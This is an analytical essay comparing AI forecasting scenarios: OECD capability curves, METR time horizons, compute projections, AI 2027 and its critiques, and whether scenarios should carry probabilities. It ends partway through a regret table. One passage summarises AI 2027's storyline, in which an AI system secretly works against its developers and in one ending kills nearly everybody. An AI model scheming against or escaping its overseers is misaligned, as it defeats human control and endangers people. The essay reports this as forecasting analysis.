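If progress stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, and people still have to write detailed prompts and check the results. If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants for clearly defined jobs that take a person hours or days. If progress continues, they handle many fully digital professional tasks that take a person a month, while people set the goals and limits. If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work.

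Each scenario has a historical precedent. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, at roughly 500 knots, because drag rises steeply beyond that speed. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

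Hobbs and colleagues also describe the scenarios using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The ratings for 2030 are hypothetical.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
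| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The four main scenarios assume that some abilities keep improving faster than others, much as they do now. Eight variants relax that assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory stays at 3, which also holds back social interaction and problem solving. In "Simple Robots", overall progress slows while both physical abilities rise to 3.

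Besides extrapolating trends, the team reviewed the literature, mapped drivers, interviewed nine researchers and had an OECD expert group review the drafts. The interviewees expected something like the slowing or continuing scenario, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

Each scenario allows for several causes. Progress could stall because the methods reach a technical limit, investors leave, the public is wary or governments stop it on purpose. A minister would respond very differently to a technical limit than to a ban the next government could lift, yet both belong to the same scenario. The scenarios therefore show how far AI might get by 2030, but they do not separate the momentum of trends from the effects of decisions.

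### Deriving the curves

The extrapolations use METR's time horizons for seven kinds of task. For software, which has the best data, they start from GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success. The methods annex gives GPT-5's horizon at 50% success as 217 minutes in its text but 137 in its table. METR's figure is about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so 217 is probably a misreading of "2:17". The mistake does not seem to have affected the scenarios. The stalling scenario ends at double the starting value, and twice 137 minutes is 4.6 hours, close to the 4 hours that the OECD paper lists for software.

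In the other three scenarios the horizon keeps doubling, but the time each doubling takes may change. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = D + Dr + \dots + Dr^{n-1} = D\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues use METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. In the continuing scenario every doubling takes that long, so $n$ doublings simply take $7n$ months. In the slowing scenario each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating scenario 10% less. Assuming that the first doubling takes seven months in both, the sums are

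$$T_n = \frac{7\,(1.3^n - 1)}{0.3} \quad \text{(slows)}, \qquad T_n = 70\,(1 - 0.9^n) \quad \text{(accelerates)}.$$

Mid-2030 is 58 months after GPT-5's release. In the slowing scenario, setting $T_n = 58$ gives $1.3^n \approx 3.49$, or 4.76 doublings, so the horizon is $26 \times 2^{4.76}$, or about 704 minutes (12 hours). The continuing scenario has 58/7, or 8.29, doublings and reaches 135 hours. In the accelerating scenario, infinitely many doublings fit within 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in mid-2031.

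The table applies these rules to the 80% horizon. The values are arithmetic based on the OECD's rules, not figures that the OECD published.

| Scenario | Each doubling takes | May 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Growth stops after one | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 30% longer than the last | 62 minutes | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Continues | Seven months | 63 minutes | 13 hours | 135 hours |
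| Accelerates | 10% less than the last | 64 minutes | 34 hours | Over the one-month cap since mid-2029 |

Hobbs and colleagues stop every curve at one month because they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that. Their month is 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month including nights and weekends. METR's horizons measure working time, so the cap is equivalent to about 18 weeks, or more than four months, of work at 40 hours a week.

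The same convention affects the published figures. In the continuing scenario, AI systems succeed half the time at software tasks of "24 days". Eight doublings of 137 minutes make 35,072 minutes, which is about 24 days of 24 hours or 73 working days of eight hours. A reader who assumes the 24 days are working days will think the tasks take about five weeks, a third of their actual length.

The same method gives stranger results for other kinds of task. The horizon for using a computer to achieve a specific goal starts at 1.8 minutes and doubles every four months, while the horizon for driving without human help starts at 93 minutes and doubles every 20 months. Over 58 months, the first grows about 23,000-fold and the second about sevenfold. In the continuing scenario, systems therefore go from managing less than two minutes of computer use in 2025 to over a month by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues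 acknowledge that the trends outside software are based on less data.

### How much depends on the 10%

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up in the accelerating scenario "relatively arbitrary" and estimate when the scenario would arrive at other rates: 2027 if each doubling comes 30% faster than the last, 2034 if it comes 3% faster, and 2037 if the doublings do not speed up. They do not say what horizon counts as arrival, but all of their dates are consistent with twenty doublings.

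| Each doubling takes | Time for twenty doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less than the last | 23 months | 2027 |
| 10% less | 61 months | 2030 |
| 3% less | 106 months | 2034 |
| The same time | 140 months | 2037 |

Twenty doublings would turn 26 minutes into more than 200 years of full-time work. No test could measure a horizon that long, and the team stops trusting the measure at far shorter ones. The table is still useful because it shows that slightly changing an assumption nobody can estimate well moves the date by several years.

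The slowing scenario depends on a similar choice. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, rather than 30% longer, the 80% horizon in mid-2030 would be 35 hours instead of 12.

### What METR measured by May 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Press reports put the model's 80% horizon at over three hours, and Naam puts it at four. The three OECD scenarios in which the horizon keeps growing imply 62 to 64 minutes for that month. Even the lower figure is about three times what the accelerating scenario implies, and that scenario does not reach three hours until early 2027.

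Part of the gap arises because METR changed its tests. In January it introduced a larger task set, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the curves should start at about 40 minutes instead of 26. The three scenarios would then imply 95 to 100 minutes by May, still about half of what METR measured.

A faster pace could explain the rest. Several estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months, and nine months of growth at that rate gives

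$$40 \times 2^{9/4} \approx 190 \text{ minutes},$$

or a little over three hours. Steady exponential growth is therefore enough to explain the result, without any shortening of the doublings. The measurement counts against the seven-month doubling time, which all three curves share, but it hardly helps to choose between them. In May they were only about two minutes apart, and METR's confidence intervals are far wider than that. The curves separate later, and by mid-2028 the accelerating scenario is about seven times as high as the slowing one.

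The result rules out a stall at 52 minutes on this kind of software task, but progress could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau.

It does not rule out the slowing scenario's figure for 2030 either. Starting from three hours, the horizon needs only two doublings in four years to reach that scenario's 12 hours. It needs about five and a half to reach the continuing scenario's 135 hours, or one every nine months, much slower than the recent pace. If doublings kept taking four months, the horizon would pass the cap around the end of 2028, about half a year before the accelerating scenario does. The scenarios' labels no longer match their numbers, so a planner who wants to keep using the set should restart the curves from the latest measurement and choose a new doubling time.

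One measure also covers only a small part of what the scenarios describe. A software horizon is no evidence about robots, and very little about whether an AI system can follow a conversation among several people or learn a job over months. The measurement itself is uncertain too, because METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, which it considers unreliable above 16 hours.

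### Training compute in the Centre's scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations instead wrote the stories of its five scenarios first and then chose numbers to describe them, so the numbers illustrate the stories but do not test them. To project the largest training run completed each year, it started from xAI's Grok 3, which it counted as the largest run of 2024, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It gave each scenario a yearly growth factor and a second factor that reduces growth over time as the limits on scaling tighten.

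One way to apply the second factor is to multiply the growth factor by it every year. In Plateau, for example, compute would grow 2.5-fold in 2025 and 1.75-fold in 2026. If $g$ is the first year's growth and $d$ the decay factor, the largest run of 2030 is

$$4.6 \times 10^{26} \times g^6 \times d^{15},$$

because there are six years of growth and the decay factor enters $0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15$ times. Another way is to shrink only the yearly increase, so that a rise of 150% becomes one of 105%. The table gives both results. Each leaves out the adjustments that the Centre makes for particular events.

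| Scenario | First year's growth | Decay factor | 2030, growth factor shrinks | 2030, only the increase shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | $5.3 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | $1.2 \times 10^{28}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | $4.7 \times 10^{28}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | $7.3 \times 10^{28}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{29}$ |
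| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{29}$ |

In the first version, Plateau's growth factor drops below 1 in 2028, so its largest training run comes in 2027. This fits the story, in which a company makes one last enormous run that year. In the second version, training runs keep growing until 2030, and the final one is twenty times larger.

The decay factors matter more than the first-year growth rates. In the first version, Take-off ends with about 330 times as much compute as Plateau. The difference in first-year growth (2.5 versus 3.5) accounts for a factor of only 7.5, and the difference in decay accounts for a factor of 43.

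The Centre took $10^{29}$ FLOP, from Epoch AI's study of scaling, as an upper bound for 2030. Both versions of Take-off exceed this bound, although the Centre allows a scenario's story to justify going beyond its standard limits. The Centre also adjusts its curves for contingent events, which the OECD's smooth curves cannot include. A major AI incident slows growth in Diplomacy from 2028, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race. In one ending of Plateau, growth speeds up in 2029 because developers urgently want models that can defend against AI-driven cyberattacks.

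All five scenarios assume that training compute will grow more slowly than it does now. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but even Take-off starts at 3.5-fold and then slows. Even so, early evidence suggests that the Centre's figures were too high. Plateau implies a run of about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2025, but the largest known run of that year, Grok 4, used less than half as much. Developers may have made larger runs that they haven't disclosed. If not, training runs grew more slowly than in the Centre's most pessimistic scenario, while time horizons grew faster than in the OECD's most optimistic one. The Centre warned that compute and capability may not rise together, because better algorithms and training methods also improve capability.

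The Centre measured the automation of AI research by scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre added roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones, and it expected the test to stop being informative at about 1.7. At those rates, a fast scenario would reach 1.7 in 2028 or 2029. The test would then stop being useful when it is most important to tell the scenarios apart, a problem the OECD's curves also have when they reach their cap.

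### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, the same month as the OECD paper. In it, Bengio and colleagues used the OECD's scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a more specific picture of what might happen. The report's executive summary condenses the four scenarios into one sentence, in which a lack of data or energy could slow progress and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. The OECD says its paper "contributed empirical foresight" to the Safety Report's assessment.

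The Safety Report and the OECD paper involved many of the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and was one of the nine researchers the OECD team interviewed. Six of the other eight were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and members of its writing team commented on the OECD paper. Hobbs and Docherty in turn gave feedback on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios.

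The starting point in both February publications was also soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon of 26 minutes. Three months later, the best measured horizon at 80% success was at least six times as long.

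## What does a single detailed storyline add?

The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations each described four or five futures. A writer can instead describe one future in detail, with dates, prices and specific decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, did this in August 2021 for the years 2022 to 2026. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published AI 2027, a longer storyline in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year.

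### Writing forwards

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and continued year by year. He complained that most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it. Backcasting does this on purpose, to find out what a goal requires. Kokotajlo wanted to find out where the present would lead, so he could not add an event just because the plot needed it. He still kept some steps he found implausible because he could think of nothing better, and he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

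AI 2027 used the same method with more people. The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies, governments and AI systems, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Supporting papers forecast computing power, timelines and security, among other things. The blogger Scott Alexander turned the result into a readable story.

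The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 China steals one of its models, and soon afterwards OpenBrain's AI systems can program better than its best engineers. That autumn, researchers find evidence that the newest system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using it to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually kills nearly everybody. In the other it goes back to systems that researchers can monitor, and humanity survives, with a few people holding enormous power.

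The team wrote the disastrous ending first, then added a second because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. It chose that outcome before working out the steps leading to it, so those steps deserve closer scrutiny for convenient events than the rest of the storyline.

### What the detail is good for

Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writing down every step of a possible future can show it to be more or less plausible than it seemed. Some possibilities that sound absurd turn out to be coherent, while others have plot holes that nobody can fix. Writing also raises new questions. Kokotajlo didn't ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, or who would decide that, until his 2021 story reached the age of popular chatbots.

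Detail also exposes mistakes that a vaguer account would hide. The 2021 story has AI assistants that play video games with their users. Kokotajlo now says he should have done some rough sums first, because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.

The blog Forecasting AI Futures observes that people who fear AI and people who don't each imagine specific stories that the other side can easily refute. Writing down a storyline with dates at least lets critics say which step fails. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) went further and answered AI 2027 with its own predictions, including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic already counts against that prediction, though "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

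However, refuting a step does not refute the outcome. AI systems could still automate AI research even if China never steals a model. A storyline also presents very different kinds of claim as plain narrative. In AI 2027, growth in computing power extends a trend that partly has momentum, the theft depends on a decision in Beijing, and the committee's vote could go either way. According to the blog, the well-founded parts of some scenarios can't be distinguished from the wild guesses, and the remedy is to label them.

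### Ten steps at 80% each

A storyline comes true in full only if every step happens. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole path is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11.$$

Another detail can never raise this figure, yet it can make the story feel more likely. In the best-known experiments on this, published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

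Professionals make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The typical answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, but a break could also happen without an invasion. People made fewer such errors when they counted cases out of a hundred, so it may help to ask how many of a hundred possible futures would follow the story.

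Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. His co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely.

They reply that a storyline can be the best single guess and still be improbable. The same was true of the baseline in the cone about software work. A long story can also be mostly right. If a failed step doesn't change the likelihood of later steps, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the ten steps happen.

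Like the figure for the inspectorate backcast, the 11% is the chance of one path, not of the outcome. Most readers of AI 2027 care more about whether AI research gets automated at all. A 2023 paper put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1% by multiplying ten conditional probabilities. This method gives the probability of the outcome itself only if every step is necessary.

### The most likely year and the median

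The title of AI 2027 led many readers to assume that its authors thought superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of 2027. According to AXRP, the dates in the story were close to Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance of having happened) when the team started writing. By publication the estimates had begun to move, and Alexander subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

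A year can be the most likely one and still come well before the median. The percentages below are an illustration, not anybody's forecast.

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 17% | 22% |
| 2028 | 14% | 36% |
| 2029 | 11% | 47% |
| 2030 | 9% | 56% |
| After 2030, or never | 44% | |

Here 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030, and there is a 78% chance that the event has not happened by the end of 2027. Forecasts of AI often have this lopsided shape, because an event can come only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. A forecaster can therefore move the median by two years without changing the most likely year, and headlines about a "retreat" may not reflect this. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo founded, published a post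 to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

The distinction is sound, but it limits how useful a storyline is. A planner who prepares only for the most likely year neglects the other 78% of the probability. Both endings of AI 2027 share the same fast history up to the autumn of 2027.

### The dispute over the timeline model

One of the supporting papers estimated when developers would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding work of a leading company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length such a system would need. Lifland put that length at ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

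*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, examines the models' equations and code. Its main target is a type of curve that the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight and that the OECD later used for its accelerating scenario. With the forecasters' first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point. One reader restarted the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The starting point matters so little because, under the formula, the first 44 months cover the roughly 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and the last month covers everything from 15 minutes to infinity.

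The supposedly exponential option also accelerated, because the code separately assumed that AI would speed up research. Applied to past years, that assumption implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. The team had also widely shared a graph that did not come from the model.

titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, that reached Jurkovic's six-week threshold anywhere between mid-2026 and never. Two of them put it in mid-2026 and have since failed, given that Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours this autumn. The other four are still possible.

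Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments, conceded several errors, including the graph, and paid titotal $500. They also dropped an argument about shrinking delays before release after finding that it supported slower growth. But they defended the accelerating curve, arguing that moving from one-day to ten-day tasks may require many new skills, while moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks may require few. No data exist for tasks that long, so this remains a judgement. They also argued that a model that includes guesses is better than guesses alone.

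The longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the simpler model's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. This roughly doubled the time from publication to the median date.

The story did not change, plausibly because the team had used the model to check that the story was not absurd rather than to derive it, as one commenter on the critique suggested. That is a fair use of a model but a weak test, because a model that can produce 2027 or 2029 after a few repairs does not rule out much. Lifland agreed that the number of adjustable settings was a reason to distrust the forecast.

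The team released a new model in December 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to follow about one year later, and Lifland about two.

### How the 2021 storyline did

Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed exceptions. An outside reader scored the story more strictly in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) and found 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year builds on the last. The reader did the scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

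The technical predictions did better than the social ones. Kokotajlo expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which was close. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, and reasoning models soon worked this way. But he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and they did not. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and told Collier that he was probably wrong about this.

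This is an impressive record for an essay that predates ChatGPT by more than a year. But people graded this storyline partly because it had done well, so its record is less useful as evidence for the method.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured how fast events were moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the story OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but the real valuation didn't reach $500 billion until October. By the simplest calculation, two months of the story took six months in reality, a pace of about a third.

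The overall result was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because it considers computing power a poor guide to capability.

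A pace can be turned into dates by dividing the story's timings by it. In the story, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84% the period would begin in May 2027, and at 58% in April 2028. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the period to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

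Two of the scores depend on the baseline as much as on events. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty published graph. The score for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the team now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high. For example, if a story has the speed-up rise from 10% to 30% in a year, and it actually rises from 0% to 15%, the true gain is three quarters of the predicted one, but only a quarter when measured from the story's starting point.

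One of the graders wrote in a comment at Second Thoughts that, in later figures, AI revenue had moved further ahead of the story's predictions and valuation had roughly caught up with them.

The team graded itself, so it chose the measures and weights and settled the doubtful cases. It also judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, and these are easier to grade generously. But it published every score in a spreadsheet and reported a headline figure that made its own story look too fast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasts and compare them with events, which would remove the doubt about self-grading.

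The predictions for the end of 2026 are harder to meet. A run of the original model at the story's speed gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by then. Getting there from nine hours would take nearly four more doublings, or about 15 months at the recent pace. In the story, AI also speeds up research at the leading company by a factor of 1.9, the same figure METR found for progress in benchmark scores at Anthropic. The match is partly a coincidence, because the story compares research with and without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025.

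## Should AI scenarios carry probabilities?

Scenario writers disagree about whether to say how likely their scenarios are. The AI Futures Project publishes forecast dates alongside its storyline, whereas Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations considered the question and gave no probabilities.

Hobbs and colleagues didn't assign probabilities to the four OECD scenarios because they thought AI's path was too uncertain to estimate them accurately. The experts they interviewed disagreed widely, had little confidence in their own dates, and warned that unforeseen developments could matter too. The scenarios also leave out some plausible futures, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The Centre for Future Generations omitted probabilities because it wanted policymakers to discuss each future and the decisions that lead there, instead of concentrating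 on the most likely one. Better forecasting would weaken the OECD's reason, but the Centre would still want policymakers to discuss the less likely futures.

Critics reply that readers who get no probabilities supply their own. Equal weights are an obvious choice, but they depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. A reader who weights the OECD's four scenarios equally gives accelerating progress a 25% probability. If the OECD had replaced that scenario with its two variants, AGI and superintelligence, the same reader would give them 40% between them. In experiments published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they are offered.

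Unlikely dangers can get too much attention or too little. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that frightening scenarios make people neglect probability. Their extreme example is the "one percent doctrine", which treats a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. They connect it with American fears about Iraq's weapons. Officials who do use probabilities often make the opposite mistake and round small ones down to zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the aviation regulator thought a plot to use aircraft as weapons was highly unlikely, so they did not act on warnings about it.

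Montgomery and Nelson see some value in studying impacts without probabilities, but they add that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from fixing on one scenario. Probabilities can also give false confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement "complete gibberish".

### The dispute over climate scenarios

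Climate researchers debated this question twenty years earlier. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions and declined to call any of them more likely than another. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the upper part of that range was. Without an estimate from the experts, they would have to guess. A reader who considers every temperature in the range equally likely gives warming above 4.5°C a chance of

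$$\frac{5.8 - 4.5}{5.8 - 1.4} \approx 30\%.$$

If the reader instead assumes that the probability peaks in the middle of the range and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends, the chance is about 17%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but the coming century will happen only once, and emissions depend on social choices that people have yet to make. They feared that people would mistake experts' opinions for knowledge if they were expressed as probabilities. That same year, two climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, treated the scenarios as equally likely because they had no assigned probabilities, and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C.

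A later set of four scenarios included one called RCP8.5, whose emissions were near the top of the range in studies that assumed no climate policy. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading, partly because the scenario required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended using it for the period up to 2050 because its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions had so far closely matched actual emissions. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered emissions as high as RCP8.5's unlikely.

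This history supports Schneider, because a scenario without a probability became many people's baseline. But a probability assigned in 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in China's coal use, might well have been too high. It would have needed regular revision, as would any probability for an AI scenario. The OECD's "Progress Continues" is easy to misread as a baseline too, although recent progress has been faster than it assumes.

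Analysts can partly answer Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection by stating what each probability assumes. They might estimate how fast training compute will grow if no government restricts it, and leave the choice about restrictions to governments. Such estimates are easiest for trends with momentum. For a contingent future, analysts need a separate estimate for each possible decision.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

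The Forecasting Research Institute attaches probabilities to AI scenarios. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked each group which of three scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best match for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't cover how widely people use AI.

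| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses every freelance software engineer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

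The AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Asking which scenario will be the best match makes the three scenarios cover every outcome, so their probabilities can add up to 100%. "Slow" includes a complete stall, and "rapid" includes superintelligence. The 14% for the rapid scenario is therefore the chance that it will be the best match, not the chance that every detail will come true. An earlier survey by the institute asked experts what share of a panel would choose each scenario, and the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. An expected share is different from a probability, because a forecaster who is sure that 60% of the panel will choose the moderate scenario would give it a 100% chance of winning.

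The AI experts also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. If people spread probability too evenly over three categories, the figure for rapid progress may be too high.

But experts have underestimated AI before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. The survey on the three scenarios ended in February 2026, and METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of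 at least two working days. This suggests that the software part of the slow scenario may already have come true, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks.

Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts assuming each scenario came true. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports their forecasts for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

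| Economists' median for the US in 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GDP | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour-force participation | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Probabilities let readers check these answers against one another. Weighting the three growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the 2.5% they forecast without assuming a scenario. For participation, the weighted figure is 57.6%, a little lower than their 58.3% forecast without a scenario. The forecasts are roughly consistent, since medians don't have to average exactly.

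The economists were much less sure how rapid progress would affect growth. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 under that scenario runs from 1% to 7%, far wider than the gap between the slow and rapid medians. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of when such AI would arrive. A finance ministry might therefore learn more from research on those effects than from a better estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

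Other projects attach forecasts to conditions or scenarios. In a pilot with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would advance, and how it would affect society, if AI systems achieved certain test results. Test results are easier to check than a broad scenario. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) built four scenarios for 2030 and asked workshop participants to forecast related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers described the results as having "low to moderate resilience".

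### Regret and thresholds

Planners can often choose a policy without agreeing on exact probabilities. Suppose a labour ministry wants to prepare for office workers losing their jobs to AI. It can wait, start a small retraining scheme that it can expand later, or build a full national programme now. The invented costs below, in hundreds of millions of dollars, include the ministry's spending and the harm it fails to prevent. The figure in brackets is the *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best policy for that scenario.

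| Policy | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (15) | 120 (70) | 70 |
| Small scheme | 15 (15) | 25 (0) | 60 (10) | 15 |
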